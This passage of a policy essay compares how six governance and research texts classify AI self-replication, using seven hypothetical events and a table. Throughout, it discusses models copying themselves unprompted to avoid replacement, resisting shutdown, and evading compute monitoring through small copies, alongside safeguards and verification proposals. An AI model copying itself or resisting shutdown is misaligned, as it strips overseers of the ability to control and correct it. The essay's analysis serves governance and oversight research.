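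They recommend having the first two safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's internal research, which they define as the point where giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the software engineers and researchers. They recommend having the other two ready before agents can rapidly, for example within a year, improve AI until it can disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. To meet this second threshold, the agents must need "little human assistance" and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

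Clymer and colleagues explain that last phrase as help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. This helps interpret the Beijing clause, which requires "assistance" without specifying how much. If a few non-specialists count as little help in a research programme, typing a password for an agent is surely too little assistance to satisfy the clause.

The security safeguard applies to copying almost unchanged. Clymer and colleagues worry about agents that copy their software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving, perhaps becoming dangerous only months or years later. Protecting the weights prevents this, and no one has to judge whether a copy was approved.

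Monitoring computing power carries over less well. Clymer and colleagues mention agents that use machines meant for experiments to copy themselves elsewhere, but their monitoring is designed to detect egregious misuse. A small model running on one graphics processor would barely add to a large company's total computing use. To catch it, the developer would need a list of every authorized instance and a way to find any others.

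Approving a copy requires less understanding than approving a research programme. The copy behaves like the original, so the approver mainly needs to know where it will run, what it can access, how many more copies it may make and who can stop it. If the original has a hidden flaw, though, approving copies spreads it.

The timing does not carry over to Fudan's open-weight models, which copied themselves long before AI could automate most research. The safeguards also help little once anyone can download a model, because they depend on a developer controlling its own weights and machines. Clymer and colleagues present their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a developer can accept them without promising to stop anything.

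### Seven events under six texts

In the table, "yes" means an event fits what a text forbids, warns about or counts as replication, and "unclear" means the wording does not settle whether it fits. Unless stated otherwise, copies include the weights and run on a different machine. The models in the laboratory test and the criminal's attack are open-weight.

| Event | Beijing statement | Seoul ministers | TC260, 3.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Fudan test, 2025 | OpenAI replication definition, 2025 |
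|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An engineer tells a coding agent to deploy a second instance on a company server | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| 2. An agent starts helper copies under written standing permission | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. A model copies itself in a laboratory test because testers told it to | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| 4. A model copies itself unprompted to avoid replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
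| 5. A criminal sets a model to spread on other people's machines | Yes | Unclear | Yes, as misuse | Yes, filed under misuse | Yes | Unclear |
| 6. A model resists shutdown and makes no copy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 7. A model trains a stronger successor and a human signs off | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |

No row gets the same verdict from every text. The texts come closest to agreeing on the unprompted copy, which only OpenAI's definition excludes, and the approved successor, which only the Beijing statement might include.

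### Disagreements that come from approval

The engineer's second instance is harmless by any ordinary standard, but it is unclear whether it counts as autonomous replication under the Beijing statement, because the agent had approval but no assistance. Under the Shanghai definition, the answer depends on whether ordering the copy, or watching the agent make it, counts as supervision. The copy does count under Fudan's rule, which has no exemption for copies made on a human's order.

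This result could change if the agent uses a model that stays on its developer's servers, as many coding agents do. When such an agent starts a second instance, it copies its scaffold and connects the copy to the same weights, so the second instance would not be a complete replica under Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition. A regulator would therefore need to know how a product works before applying even the most exact of these texts.

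The Seoul ministers' word "permission" clearly includes a written arrangement made in advance, so their text probably doesn't cover the helper copies. Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition probably does cover them if nobody supervises the agent as it starts each one.

The texts lead to similar verdicts on the criminal for different reasons. The Beijing statement applies because an open-weight model can copy itself whether or not anyone consents. TC260 covers the attack in its warnings about people who spread autonomous cyberweapons. Under the Seoul wording, the copying had explicit human approval, though from someone who had no right to give it.

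These reasons would affect who is blamed after a real attack. Under the Beijing approach, the developer would bear some of the blame because the model should not have had the ability, whereas under TC260's approach most of the blame would fall on the attacker. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. These developers would therefore probably prefer TC260's approach.

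The successor is unclear under the Beijing statement for the same reason as the engineer's copy, because a sign-off is approval but not assistance.

Some company thresholds, such as OpenAI's for self-improvement, apply with or without human sign-off. CeSIA's *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda* quotes another, from an earlier Anthropic policy, which applied if the effective computing power behind the best model grew as much in one year as it normally would in two. At the 2018–2024 average of about 35 times a year, that meant 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. A model that trained a successor at that pace would have crossed the threshold even if a human had carefully reviewed the work.

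### Capability, attempts and acts

The texts give different verdicts on the laboratory test, in which the testers told the model to copy itself because they wanted to know whether it could. The Beijing scientists' text limits what a system is able to do, so a successful copy crosses its red line. TC260's passage is about models that break rules, so it does not cover this model, which did as its testers asked.

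The Beijing clause is better read as letting approval excuse a particular copy but not the underlying ability. If the order counted as approval and exempted the test under this clause as well, no instructed test could ever show that a model had crossed the line. But excusing only the copy has an awkward consequence for the engineer's coding agent, which has just shown the same ability.

The ministers mention capability in the Seoul statement, but the test is still unclear. Copying on request shows one part of "replication and adaptation", but it doesn't show that the model could evade oversight. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closer to the Beijing approach, since the company looks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life without waiting for an incident.

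The texts would split differently over a failed attempt. Suppose a model tries to copy itself unprompted and stops because the disk is full. It has not shown that it can replicate, so the attempt does not by itself establish a breach of the Beijing clause, and Fudan would record a failure. The attempt does suggest a propensity to evade oversight, which the Seoul ministers' statement covers. Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, argued in a 2024 UNESCO publication that a rule should forbid attempts "successful or otherwise", because they show unacceptable intent. Pan and colleagues quote this passage beside the Beijing clause, although the two rules would give different verdicts on this attempt.

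A regulator could reasonably want both rules. Russell's rule is better for catching a dangerous tendency early, since a model that fails to replicate itself today may succeed after an upgrade. For open-weight models, the capability rule is better because users can supply the intent themselves.

### What the texts bundle with copying

OpenAI's definition excludes the model that avoids replacement because copying itself once, unprompted, does not show the other abilities the definition lists, such as supporting itself. The criminal's attack might meet the definition if it caused enough damage by methods that OpenAI does not track in another category.

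The texts differ on a model that disables its off switch but stays where it is. The Seoul ministers' and TC260's texts cover it because they list several ways to escape control, any one of which is enough. The Beijing clause and the Chinese laboratory definitions leave it out because they concern copying.

The headings also change over time. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, reports that the company merged its misalignment and AI research categories. A model that resists shutdown and one that trains its successor could now come under the same heading at DeepMind, but not in the Beijing statement.

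Bundling can also hide how serious an event is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works and finds that definitions of loss of control vary widely. It proposes three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A copy that an engineer deletes within a minute would be at most a "deviation". Copies that did great damage and were very difficult to contain would be "bounded" loss of control. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Such a scale would help the Seoul ministers and TC260 more than the testers, because the two official texts put events of very different severity under one heading.

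### Nationality or kind of author?

The verdicts do not split by nationality. TC260 and the Fudan team are both Chinese, but they give opposite verdicts on four of the seven events: the engineer's copy, the helpers, the laboratory test and the shutdown case. TC260 and the Seoul ministers agree on five events and give opposite verdicts on none, even though China did not sign the ministers' statement.

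The kind of author explains more about the verdicts. Both official texts focus on whether people remain in control, so they allow approved copying but not resistance to shutdown. The Beijing scientists and the Fudan researchers never directly contradict each other, because both focus on what a system can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, yet its verdicts are closer to Fudan's than to TC260's. It writes tests, so it needs a copy to be something an engineer can recognise. An author's purpose may therefore matter more than whether the author is a scientist or an official.

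The companies' texts differ from one another. DeepMind's current text covers models that interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down, so it would probably cover both the copy made to avoid replacement and the shutdown case, as the official texts do. OpenAI's 2023 threshold would have covered the copy if the model had taken its own weights past the company's security, but OpenAI's current definition does not.

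Seven events are a small sample, and different ones would change the counts. For instance, including an agent that earned money and rented its own server would make OpenAI's definition agree more often with the others. But TC260 and Fudan differ too much for there to be a single "Chinese definition" of replication.

### Does vague agreement help?

Supporters of broad wording may argue that parties can agree on general terms first and define them later. In their FAQ, the *Global Call* organisers leave definitions to later "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They report some progress, with participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly identifying the same six areas of concern, including loss of control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports on a December 2025 London meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, concludes that past AI summits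 built momentum and shared expectations without "full technical or legal resolutions". If officials had first had to settle the status of helper copies, they might never have signed anything in Seoul.

Broad wording can also be a deliberate precaution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. The phrase is broad because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The same reasoning could apply to replication.

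Later work can turn the principle into something inspectors can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) shows how to move from a general goal to a rule, and then to a specific requirement about models, data or code. For replication, the goal might be that no model spreads without approval. The rule could require operators to register every running copy of their most capable models, and inspectors could compare the register with what is running on the operators' machines. But the paper covers only large-scale development and deployment, so its methods would not find a small model on a stranger's television box.

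The Clymer paper is the best example of the process working. Chinese and Western researchers took the clause from Beijing, admitted that part of it was unclear, and agreed on safeguards a year later. But they restated the red line as a rule about AI improving itself or other AI systems, and left out copying. The half of the clause on replication has not yet received similar treatment.

Critics of vague wording have a strong case about enforcement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces efforts to set thresholds from the Seoul texts onwards and finds the definitions largely qualitative, without the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. CeSIA warns in its agenda that companies can "move the goalposts" by reinterpreting a vague threshold to allow their next model. With replication, a company could keep the same wording but call a standing permission "explicit" when its own agent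 spreads and demand approval for each copy when a competitor's does.

Governments could do the same. Participants at the London meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. In discussing military systems, they also noted that it is hard to verify whether a human has reviewed a decision or merely rubber-stamped it. An approval clause has the same problem, because an inspector can find a copy on a server but cannot easily tell how carefully anyone considered the approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as widely applicable, and they might help here, since colleagues often know whether a sign-off was genuine.

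After an incident, governments would have to settle these questions quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hopeful scenario in which the world deletes every copy of a dangerous system, treats the event as a warning and agrees to restrict new training runs. This scenario assumes governments agree on what went wrong. If a criminal spread a Chinese open-weight model across computers in American homes, one government might call it a dangerous release and the other an ordinary cyberattack, and each could cite existing texts in support.

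Vague wording therefore seems useful for getting replication onto an agenda but risky as the basis for a response. The risk grows as models improve, because officials will have less time to argue about definitions while copies are spreading. Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to treat a few specific events, without negotiating a full definition. The criminal's attack would be a good place to start, since almost everyone wants to prevent it and the current texts disagree mainly about who is responsible.
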